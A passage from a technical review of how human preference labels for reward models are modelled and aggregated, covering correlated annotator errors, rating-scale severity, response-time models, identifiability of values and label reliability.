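Dawid and Skene's method is least trustworthy when annotators tend to make the same mistakes, because it estimates each annotator's accuracy from their agreement with the others. Suppose one annotator has an accuracy of 0.8, and two others, each with an accuracy of 0.7, rely on the same faulty reference and always give identical labels. The first annotator chooses A and the other two choose B. A model that uses the correct accuracies but assumes independent errors gives B a probability of 58%. The two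 matching votes are one piece of evidence, and counting them once gives A a probability of 63%.

The learner does even worse if it has to estimate the accuracies. The pair never disagree, so the best fit to the labels treats both as perfectly accurate and estimates the third annotator's accuracy at 0.62, even though the third is the most accurate of the three. In the two-summaries example, if the same people kept missing the errors, the method would assign lower accuracies to the minority who noticed them.

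*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that adding judges does not always make the combined labels more accurate, even when every judge is right more often than not. In the cases it constructs, a method that treats the judges as independent keeps making a fixed share of errors as judges are added, while a method given the pattern of dependence makes almost none. The paper's alternative adds a term for each pair of judges who tend to vote together, and it outperformed the older methods on three real tasks with AI judges.

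The losses can be large in practice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically, and counted a label as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391 on the main dataset, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Human annotators did better, with figures between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets, but their errors also overlapped.

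### Rating scales and severe annotators

A rating from 1 to 5 involves four thresholds instead of one. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2013) models how annotators grade search results by relevance. The annotator perceives the true value plus normal noise and reports the grade whose interval contains the perceived value, with boundaries at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. If the true value is 3.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the annotator reports a 3 about 38% of the time, a 4 about 29% and a 2 about 20%. The noise is smaller for expert annotators and larger for difficult items.

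Lakshminarayanan and Teh's model also includes random grading, which is the equivalent of flips in comparisons. An attentive annotator would give a result worth 4.8 the lowest grade, 1, about once in 2,000 ratings. If one rating in ten is random, this happens about once in 50, so the learner can attribute a stray 1 to inattention. They found that their model was more robust to careless annotators than the mean, the median or a majority vote.

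A model that uses the same thresholds between ratings for everyone does not account for differences in how people use scales, where one person's 4 may be another's 3. Giving each person their own thresholds makes the scale ambiguous, because raising every value and every threshold by the same amount leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. Developers therefore have to fix a reference point, for instance by setting the average threshold to zero.

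Psychologists handle such differences with the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the items and the annotators' severity together. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, used it on 4,068 claims from AI-written answers to veterinary questions. Three veterinary experts, at least one of them a practitioner with three or more years of experience, scored each claim from 1 to 5 for the harm it could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. In their version, annotator a gives score k to a claim with harm potential v with probability

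P(k) ∝ exp( k × v − Σ τ )

where the sum runs over the annotator's thresholds τ up to and including the one for score k. The odds of a 4 against a 3 are therefore exp(v − τ₄). For a claim with v = 1, an annotator with τ₄ = 0 prefers a 4 to a 3 by odds of 2.7 to 1, and an annotator with τ₄ = 2 prefers the 3 by the same odds. They can agree entirely about the danger and still give different scores, and a plain average would depend on which of them happened to get the claim.

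Agreement on harm was moderate, at 0.467 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.623 on the simpler question of whether the cited source supported a claim. Under the Rasch model, much of the disagreement about harm came from stable differences in how the experts used the scale. Each expert's scores were about as variable as the model predicted, unlike a careless scorer's. Kartáč and colleagues then recalculated every claim's score as if an annotator with average thresholds had given it.

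The reported reliability is 0.76 for the claims and 0.99 for the annotators. The second number means that the data rank the annotators by severity very consistently, which is easy when each has scored many claims. It doesn't mean that the annotators were nearly always right. The model also can't show that the severe annotators are wrong. If the most severe expert was the only one to recognize certain dangers, adjusting for severity would remove real information.

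### Borrowing strength from the group

Estimating somebody's severity takes many ratings, and most annotators supply few. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, therefore combines each person's own estimate with the group's. The method starts from the score r that a reward model gives an answer and fits a straight line for each person:

rating = slope × r + offset + noise

The offset represents how generous the person is, and the slope how much of the scale they use. Because the reward model supplies the value of the answer, no two people need to have rated the same one. PEBS then pulls each slope and offset towards the group average:

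estimate = ω × (own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (group average), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² is the variance of people's true offsets, and V is the variance of the error in this person's estimated offset. Suppose true offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 20. After five ratings, V = 400 / 5 = 80 and ω = 0.56, so someone whose ratings averaged 18 points above the overall average gets an estimated offset of +10. After twenty ratings with the same average, the estimate would be +15.

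Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM participants who had rated answers from 0 to 100. The table gives the root-mean-square error in predicting held-out ratings.

| Line used for prediction | Error in points |
|---|---|
| None (reward model's score as it stands) | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| Each person's own line | 23.73 |
| Own line pulled towards the group | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with fitting a single line for everybody, and the offsets alone reduced it by 7.46%. PEBS began to reduce the error at five ratings per person but increased it at around three. Fitting each person separately needed about twenty ratings per person to match the single line. Age, region, education and politics were no substitute for a person's own ratings.

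PEBS did not make the reward model better at picking the better of two answers. Accuracy stayed at 68.3%, because adjusting scores with a rising straight line never changes which score is higher. PEBS is therefore useful for interpreting or combining ratings, but not directly useful for ranking answers. It also made predictions worse for 28.1% of participants. People with few ratings or unusual habits lose most from being pulled towards the average, and Raj recommends checking whether they belong disproportionately to minority groups.

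PEBS assumes that ratings are roughly continuous, with normally distributed noise. On MultiPref, where the labels are ordered categories, Raj's formula predicted an 18% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5%. In a related test that grouped ratings by prompt instead of by person, the error more than doubled with two of the four underlying language models.

### Two buttons or five points

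Graded labels contain information about severity that binary labels lose. Kagrecha and colleagues measured how much this information helps when the target is a population's views. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer, on an 11-point scale, 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with older relatives. They used the answers of up to 18 people to predict the spread of answers in a separate group of 19.

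Researchers compared simple averaging with a neural network that had learned how the first group's answers relate to the second group's. When answers were reduced to two categories, the network needed about 17 people to match averaging with 18. With five categories, it needed about 10. Averaging treats a −4 from a habitually harsh person like anyone else's −4, whereas the network can learn that other people will probably be more positive. It can learn little of this when the answers have only two categories.

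The saving is smaller in a setting closer to RLHF. When Kagrecha and colleagues scored the predictions with objectives like those used for reward models, the network needed 29% fewer people on the five-point scale. Training the network also requires answers from extra people, which reduces the overall saving in labels to 20% in their example with 10,000 questions. The study created its binary and five-point data by grouping the 11-point answers, so it doesn't show how people would have answered if given only two options. Every person also answered every question, which is rare in preference labeling.

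### Choosing a format and a model

The label format should depend on how the developer will use the labels. A five-point scale is worth the annotators' extra effort if the developer will model how each person uses it. If the training code reduces every label to "chosen" and "rejected", two buttons and a tie option preserve nearly everything the code will use. Random placement takes no extra effort in either case.

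The right annotator model depends on how many labels each person and each item has.

| Labels per person | Labels per item | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five | One | One flip rate for everybody, from pooled golden questions |
| Five to twenty | One | For ratings, a personal offset pulled towards the group; for comparisons, a shared flip rate |
| Dozens | One | A flip rate for each person, pulled towards the group |
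| Dozens | Three or more | Dawid–Skene with one accuracy per person if there is a right answer; a Rasch model for graded ratings |
| Hundreds | Three or more | Dawid–Skene with full confusion matrices |

These boundaries are rough and come from counting the probabilities to be estimated. *AGORA* (2026) points out that a full confusion matrix for K grades has K(K − 1) free probabilities per judge, which is 2 for a binary label and 20 for a five-point scale. Thirty ratings from one person cannot determine 20 probabilities. The same paper notes that Dawid and Skene's model is misspecified when quality is continuous, which is another reason to prefer thresholds for graded ratings.

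Paying for several labels per item can be worthwhile when annotators' mistakes are independent. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven votes per item, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The advantage fell to about three points when none of the simulated annotators was adversarial. The simulated votes were all independent, so shared errors would reduce the benefit further.

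A developer who can afford only one label for most items can still have every annotator label the same small set of perhaps 50 items, including some golden questions (items with known answers). The shared items show which annotators rate severely and which ones disagree with each other, and the golden questions can reveal errors that all the annotators share.

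## Checking what the labels can and cannot determine

A feedback model is identifiable if unlimited labels would determine its unknown values. The model already gives the probability of every label, so a developer can test this before buying any labels by looking for different sets of values that give exactly the same probabilities. If two such sets lead to different decisions, no amount of data can show which set is correct, as happened with errors that evaluators never notice.

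Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and annotators follow the logistic rule with β = 1. They prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time, and A to C 88% of the time. The developer has four unknowns, the three values and β, and works out how a slight change in each would affect the three choice rates. The rates stay the same if all three values rise by the same amount, or if β rises and the gaps between the values shrink in proportion. The labels therefore determine only two numbers, β times the gap between A and B and β times the gap between B and C. For a large model, a computer can do the same by putting the effects in a matrix, with a row for each possible comparison and a column for each unknown, and finding the combinations of changes that leave every rate the same.

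Small changes reveal only nearby ambiguities, so the developer should also simulate labels from known values and fit the model from several distant starting points. An ambiguity remains if two fits predict the labels equally well but rank the answers differently.

### The constant and the scale

The two ambiguities in this example are usually harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that adding a constant to every value, or multiplying every value by a positive number, doesn't change which behavior is best. A choice rate of 75% fits both β = 1 with a gap of 1.1 and β = 2 with a gap of 0.55, so developers lose nothing when they set β to 1.

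The constant is harmless only when the scores being compared belong to answers to the same prompt. Annotators compare only such answers, so each prompt has its own constant, and an answer that scores 3 on one prompt may be no better than an answer that scores 1 on another. This doesn't affect reinforcement learning, because the language model only chooses among answers to a given prompt. But a developer who used the scores to find the prompts that the model handles worst would be relying on differences that the labels don't determine.

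The labels cannot distinguish a larger β from a larger gap, which becomes harmful when β varies between topics, qualities or annotators. In the earlier example, annotators judged clarity more reliably than correctness, so assuming β = 1 for both led the reward model to prioritize clarity over correctness.

If β varies between annotators, the developer can have them label some of the same pairs. The log-odds of a choice equal β times the gap, so on every shared pair they will be four times as large for an annotator with β = 2 as for one with β = 0.5. Shared pairs don't help when the same people are less reliable on one topic or quality than on another. In that case, the developer can look for pairs in which one answer is more accurate, the other is clearer, and annotators split evenly. An even split means the gap is zero whatever β is, so these pairs show how much clarity makes up for a given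 loss of accuracy, provided that annotators notice both.

### What decision times add

The time an annotator takes to choose can separate β from the gap. Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence and chooses as soon as the total reaches a threshold, +a for answer A or −a for answer B. The drift v is the average speed at which evidence builds up in favor of A, and it represents the preference gap. The threshold a represents caution. The model gives

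log-odds of choosing A = 2av

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The choices follow the logistic rule, with 2a in the role of β.

| | Threshold a | Drift v | Chooses A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty annotator, larger gap | 1 | 0.55 | 75% | 0.91 |
| Cautious annotator, smaller gap | 2 | 0.275 | 75% | 3.64 |

Choices alone can't distinguish these annotators, but the cautious one takes four times as long. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals v/a, which is 0.55 for the hasty annotator and 0.14 for the cautious one. Together with the log-odds, this ratio determines both a and v.

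*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds an estimator on the ratio and finds that response times help mainly when preferences are strong. If annotators pick A almost every time, their choices barely show whether the preference is strong or very strong, but their response times still do. The paper fits the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulates a system that has limited time to find the participant's favorite option. Using response times reduces the system's mistakes on all three datasets. The simulated people follow the model exactly, so the results test the estimator but not whether the model describes real people.

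Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the approach to neural-network reward models, with a training objective in which small errors in the predicted times have little effect on the learned values. According to their formulas, with a = 1 and a gap of 0.55, a developer who records only choices needs about 1.2 times as many labels for the same precision as one who also records times. With a gap of 3, where the better answer wins 99.75% of the time, the developer needs 34 times as many. Their method beat the standard one in a test on image preferences, but they had simulated both the choices and the times. They also assumed that everybody shares the same values.

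Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, drop that last assumption. Suppose one person in five strongly prefers A (v = 4), everyone else slightly prefers B (v = −0.5), and a = 1. The average gap is 0.4 in favor of A, yet A gets only 42% of the choices. Those with the strong preference decide in 0.25 units of time on average and the others in 0.92, so a learner that gives fast choices more weight can recover the average gap. Echenique and colleagues prove that this works even if every annotator is anonymous and labels only one pair, and they estimate the unknown threshold from the fastest responses.

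They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They wanted to recover the average relative importance of money and delay, which they had calculated by fitting the logistic rule to each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices, their estimate was within about 4 degrees of the target direction, while the standard method stayed 6 to 7 degrees away. The practical gain was small because the standard method was already close.

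The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) likewise fixes the threshold when it shows that response times let a model adapt to people with unfamiliar values, which choices alone do not always allow. The drift-diffusion model also fixes the amount of noise in the evidence. If one annotator's noise, drift and threshold are all twice another's, their choices and response times are the same. Response times therefore measure a gap only relative to a person's own noise, and comparing the strength of two people's preferences still requires an assumption.

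Reading time is a more practical obstacle. Sawarni and colleagues note that the time people need to read the options may depend on the text. If the hasty annotator in the table spends one extra unit of time reading and the developer counts it as decision time, the inferred gap falls from 0.55 to 0.38. Two long answers can take minutes to read, and Li and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' attention varies.

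Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore use only the order of the times, and only within groups of similar labels, such as those from one annotator. The fastest label in a group should have the largest gap. For two labels with gaps s₁ and s₂, where the first was faster, the method maximizes the probability

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which has to come last. If a group contains only one label, the formula reduces to exp(s) / (exp(s) + 1), the ordinary logistic rule. In synthetic tests where some groups answered faster than others, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match standard training. Its test on language used agreement between annotators instead of response times, so its value for timed labels on real chatbot answers is still unknown.

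*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that noisy choices cannot reveal preferences without an assumption about the distribution of the noise, and that a condition on response times can also replace this assumption. Suppose a person sees B as better by 0.5 on 60% of occasions and A as better by 3.25 on the other 40%. On average A is better by 1, but the person usually picks B. The choices of A would be noticeably faster than the choices of B.

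### Separating values from biases

The logistic rule has another ambiguity, which testing small changes to the unknowns would not reveal. Reversing the sign of β and of every value leaves all the choice rates unchanged. An annotator who likes good answers and usually picks what they like produces the same labels as one who likes bad answers and usually picks what they dislike. Developers exclude the second possibility by requiring β to be positive, an assumption that is easy to overlook and that the labels cannot confirm.

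Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which contains the person's values, and a planner p, which turns values into behavior and includes every skill, bias and habit. The observed behavior is p(R). Even perfect knowledge of this behavior in every situation doesn't determine R, because any reward function fits when paired with a planner that produces the observed behavior regardless of values.

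If an annotator picks a fluent summary with an error over an accurate one, all of these explanations fit that label, and we can extend each to fit every other label the annotator will ever give.

| Values | Planner |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is good | Aims for the best answer but overlooks some errors |
| Accuracy is bad | Aims for the worst answer but overlooks the same errors |
| Whatever the annotator picks is good | Always picks the best answer |
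| Whatever the annotator picks is bad | Always picks the worst answer |
| Nothing matters | Follows a fixed habit |

A developer who accepts the explanation in the top row should train the model to write accurate summaries, and one who accepts the third should train it to write fluent ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an agent does without knowing the true reward function, some reward function consistent with the human's behavior makes the agent's loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

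When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function, and argue that this preference doesn't help. Running the planner on the reward function generates the behavior, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The last three explanations in the table are about as simple as an explanation can be, because a few extra lines of code turn a description of the behavior into any of them. The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which choices were mistakes and how bad they were. Reversing a planner and its values takes only two minus signs, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first.

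This argument depends on the programming language used to measure length, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, on the grounds that people disagree about what is rational and have never found a simple rule for it. If the shortest way to describe everything a person does is instead to list their values once and add a planner, the sensible explanation would be about as short as the others, and simplicity would not favor any of them. Simplicity would not rule out the reversed explanation in either case, because its length does not depend on the conjecture.

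More evidence of the same kind doesn't help. If response times count as behavior, a planner that ignores values can still produce the observed times. Response times are informative about values only if we assume that people decide faster when the difference in value between the options is larger. Similarly, what people say about their own values is evidence only if we assume that they are trying to tell the truth and partly succeeding.

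A learner needs assumptions about values or planning that it can't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number will be enough. They note that people constantly judge what others want and where others went wrong, and that these judgments often agree, so people must already share some assumptions.

Golden questions, whose correct answers the developer already knows, are one practical source of evidence about what an annotator is aiming for. An annotator who picks the accurate summary on 95% of them is probably not aiming for the worst answer, as long as they treat other pairs the same way. Golden questions work well when the target is a written standard, because the developer can apply the standard to some cases directly. They work less well when the target is the annotator's own considered view, because nobody else knows the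 correct answers.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn demonstrators' biases from demonstrations on a range of similar tasks. They concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022).

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows how assumptions about a person who is still discovering what they like affect what we can learn from their choices. For example, a viewer might try several film genres before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, we can find their favorite genre by copying their latest choice. We can't learn how much they prefer it, because a viewer who slightly prefers thrillers and one who loves them may both end up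 watching nothing else. If we assume instead that the viewer chooses by the exponential rule, with a known β and estimates that converge to the true values, the frequencies of their choices also reveal the sizes of the gaps between the genres' values. This determines the values up to an added constant, which we can remove by fixing their sum.

### When the feedback model is slightly wrong

Even with good assumptions, no feedback model will match people exactly. Hong and colleagues studied a learner that watches demonstrations and picks the values that make those demonstrations most likely. They asked whether a small error in the feedback model can cause a large error in the values the learner infers.

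In the worst case, a small error in the model of a person's behavior can lead to a large error in the values inferred from it. This has been proved for actions that vary continuously, like the push on a joystick. For any dataset and any model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose values the learner infers with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. The proof uses a hypothetical person who, if they held certain values, would strongly favor a very narrow range of actions, and a dataset that falls in that range. A learner that knew about this quirk would infer those values, but a learner using the model, which omits the quirk, infers quite different ones. Because the range is so narrow, the quirk hardly affects the person's behavior as a whole.

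A choice between two answers has only two outcomes, so a model's large errors can't be confined to a narrow range of outcomes. If the model is nearly right about every pair, its choice rates are nearly right too. But when a choice is almost certain, nearly equal rates can correspond to quite different gaps in value. For example, a rate of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and a rate of 99.9% to a gap of 6.9.

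Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result, which covers this case. On average over datasets,

squared error in the values ≤ (2 / c) × (average divergence between person and model)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and those the model predicts from the true values. The number c measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the values move away from the best fit. For a single gap under the logistic rule, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the choice rates p that the developer considers possible. If those rates lie between 10% and 90%, 2/c is 22. If they lie between 1% and 99%, it is 202. A developer can therefore make the values less sensitive to a wrong model by choosing pairs that are not too easy.

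The bound requires that both the person and the model respond smoothly to values. For instance, raising the value of chocolate must never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this fails. They also assume that the values are identifiable, so the result doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. In their experiments with simulated people who underestimated chance events or were short-sighted, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred values. They then recorded ten people trying to land a spacecraft in a video game, trained a program to imitate them, and treated this program as the true human. The learner's estimate of the players' goal improved as its model of them moved from near-perfect play towards the imitation.

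Modeling people as merely noisy can be a large error, though. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared a learner given the correct bias with one that assumed noisy but otherwise rational choice. The second learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behavior. In one case, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A learner that assumes only noise infers that the person values the two rewards almost equally.

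When the learner knew the bias, biased behavior was often more informative than rational behavior. In a simulated driving task, drivers who planned well ahead merged in the same way however much they valued speed, while short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they valued speed highly enough. There were four possible sets of values, so the learner could gain at most 1.386 nats of information. It gained 0.696 nats from watching the most short-sighted drivers and 0.004 from watching those who planned furthest ahead.

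Errors in preference labels can show how much better one answer is than another. An annotator who never makes a mistake picks the better answer every time, whether the difference in value is 0.5 or 2. A noisy annotator with β = 1 picks it 62% of the time when the difference is 0.5 and 88% of the time when it is 2. Using these errors depends on knowing what kind of errors people make. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed only noise. They tested this only on simulated people, and real annotators may combine several biases.

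### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. For example, it might assume that a taxi passenger had considered borrowing a bicycle when the passenger never thought of it.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) simulated robots that were wrong about which options a person had considered. Each robot learned from a person who demonstrated a route through a small grid world, where the aim was to reach a goal and avoid lava. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake. When the person had considered the best route, the average loss was also close to zero, whether the robot assumed too many options or too few. When the person had missed the best route, the average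 loss was 0.23 if the options the robot assumed included everything the person had considered, and 2.06 if they left some of those options out. The largest single loss was 24.7.

The worst losses came from robots that learned the opposite of what the person wanted. Suppose a person knows only two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list of options includes that route and several better ones but not the rejected one, the person seems to have chosen the route with the most lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set of options when in doubt, which makes this reversal less likely. That advice would not have helped with the taxi passenger, because the learner's set was already too large.

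Comparisons largely avoid this problem, but only if the developer correctly records which options the user saw. Suppose a user picks draft B, worth 1, over draft C, worth 0. Software later pairs B with a better answer A, worth 3, that the user never saw, and records B as the winner. Every label produced this way can favor the worse answer, and the annotators' flip rate would not explain the errors.

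### Checks and signs of failure

A developer can run most of these checks on simulated labels or a small pilot. Some failures don't show up in ordinary labels, so the last column also lists signs that appear only in other data.

| Check | How to run it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Add 1 to every value for one prompt | The predicted labels stay the same, but a planned use of the scores gives a different result |
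| Scale | Double β and halve the gaps for one topic or annotator | The predicted labels stay the same, but the balance between topics or qualities changes |
| Other ambiguities | Simulate labels from known values and fit the model from distant starting points | Equally good fits rank the answers differently |
| Decision times | Compare times within one annotator, for answers of similar length | Pairs that split annotators evenly take no longer than easy ones |
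| Values and biases | Compare labels on golden questions with the known answers | Ordinary labels fit well, but annotators miss the same kind of golden question again and again |
| Wrong feedback model | Simulate labels from a plausible rival model and fit the intended one | The error in the values stops shrinking as the number of labels grows |
| Choice set | Record every option shown, and ask some annotators what they considered | Someone chooses an option the model treats as impossible, or didn't notice one it assumes they rejected |

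## Measuring error with repeated labels and consistency tests

Measuring the errors in real labels means asking people the same question more than once and seeing how much their answers change.

### What each kind of repeat removes

Suppose annotators rate answers from 0 to 100, and their ratings miss the target value for four reasons. An error that everyone makes, such as overlooking the same flaw, has a variance of 25. Each annotator's own lasting error has a variance of 100, and the wording of the question adds 50. Whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as attention, adds 225. The total is 400, so a single rating is typically off by 20 points. The average of n ratings has

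error variance = shared error + redrawn error / n

Which errors are shared depends on what the developer repeats. The table compares four ways to spend nine ratings on one answer.

| Nine ratings from | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator, one wording, nine occasions | 25 + 100 + 50 + 225/9 = 200 | 14.1 |
| One annotator, nine wordings | 25 + 100 + 50/9 + 225/9 = 156 | 12.5 |
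| Nine annotators, one wording | 25 + 100/9 + 50 + 225/9 = 111 | 10.5 |
| Nine annotators, nine wordings | 25 + 100/9 + 50/9 + 225/9 = 67 | 8.2 |

The developer can estimate these variances from the repeats. Half the average squared difference between two ratings of an answer equals the variance of everything that changed between them. This is 225 when one person rates the answer on two occasions, 275 when the wording also changes, and 325 when two people rate it with the same wording. Subtracting 225 from the other two figures gives 50 for wording and 100 for annotators. Repeats cannot reveal an error that everyone makes, because it cancels out of every difference, so the developer needs golden questions to detect it.

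Annotators can be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they later saw a pair again in reversed order, no rating moved by more than one point. Agreement between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By contrast, Abercrombie et al. (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, found that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks, and that researchers in the field rarely report this rate.

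Repeating the wrong thing can make a result look much firmer than it is. For *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. A conventional analysis found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. None remained significant once the analysis allowed for the possibility that three other annotators would have favored other models. The reliability of the ranking is

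G = S / (S + R/annotators + I/sentences + E/(annotators × sentences))

where S is the variance between models, R is the variance from annotators favoring different models, I is the variance from sentences favoring different models, and E is the rest. The study had a G of 0.336. Extra sentences shrink only the last two terms, so with three annotators no number of sentences would bring G to 0.8, a common threshold. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that 27 annotators would. Even that is optimistic, because the calculation takes the observed spread between the eight averages as real. Annotators disagreed about the models by more than the averages differed, so the true spread could be zero.

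### Reliability and validity

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, define the two terms briefly: reliability asks whether a measurement can be repeated, and validity asks whether it is correct. The reliability of a single label is

r = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the differences between answers that all the labels reflect, and E is the variance of the error that each label adds afresh. Averaging n labels divides E by n, which leads to the Spearman–Brown formula:

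reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If one label has a reliability of 0.40, the average of five labels has a reliability of 5 × 0.40 / (1 + 4 × 0.40) = 0.77. The formula assumes that every kind of error is independent across labels, so the five labels should come from five people.

Zhang and colleagues report agreement of 0.268 on MultiPref and 0.389 on HelpSteer2. If we treat these figures as the reliability of a single label, a developer would need about eleven annotators per pair on MultiPref and seven on HelpSteer2 to reach a reliability of 0.8.

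Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, checked both figures on real data. They had 46 paid graders score from 0 to 4 how well documents answered search queries. Agreement on single grades was 0.571, below the usual standard. The average of a panel, usually of three people, had a reliability of 0.802, close to the 0.80 that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

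Agreement statistics can give very different values for one set of labels when an answer is rare. The same graders said that a document fully resolved the query in only 11.8% of cases. Two graders agreed on that question about 88% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a common statistic, was 0.411 for these labels, while another statistic that depends less on how rare an answer is was 0.846.

A model can agree with human labels more often than two people agree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. But both experts make errors. If each expert independently gives the commonly accepted answer 82.7% of the time, two of them agree 71.4% of the time.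 A model that always gave the accepted answer would then match one expert in 82.7% of cases and the majority of three in 92%.

High reliability doesn't show validity, because V includes everything annotators respond to in the same way. Suppose three quarters of V comes from answer length and one quarter from accuracy. With r = 0.40, the average of a hundred labels has a reliability of 0.99, but accuracy still accounts for only a quarter of V. Something similar happened with the emojis, where the number of emojis a model used explained 78.7% of the variation between the models' average ratings.

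Pursuing agreement can reduce validity. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a study of television violence whose coders reached high agreement using a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series, which few viewers would do. Validity also depends on the target. Schmidt and colleagues told graders to take each document at face value, so every grader could give a high grade to a relevant document that contained a false claim. Those grades might be a valid measure of relevance, but they shouldn't be used to measure truth.

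### Labels without a settled preference

These calculations assume that an annotator has a stable judgment to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often don't. They say standard practice assumes that each annotator has a preference about the answer, that the task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the signal when annotators disagree. Research on respecting different values has challenged the third assumption, and Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two. They accept that both are reasonable when the criterion is clear, people already have stable views and the interface does not distort them, as when one answer is plainly better.

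Their doubts come from sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. He called such answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later showed that people also form preferences while answering, so they choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate".

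Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types. They illustrate these types with scores on a 100-point scale from PRISM that a single annotator gave to the same answer on different occasions.

| Type | Example | Scores | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference exists | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
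| Measurement artifact: the annotator misread the answer or the task | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 | Fix the interface or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, though perhaps not fully settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Train on it |

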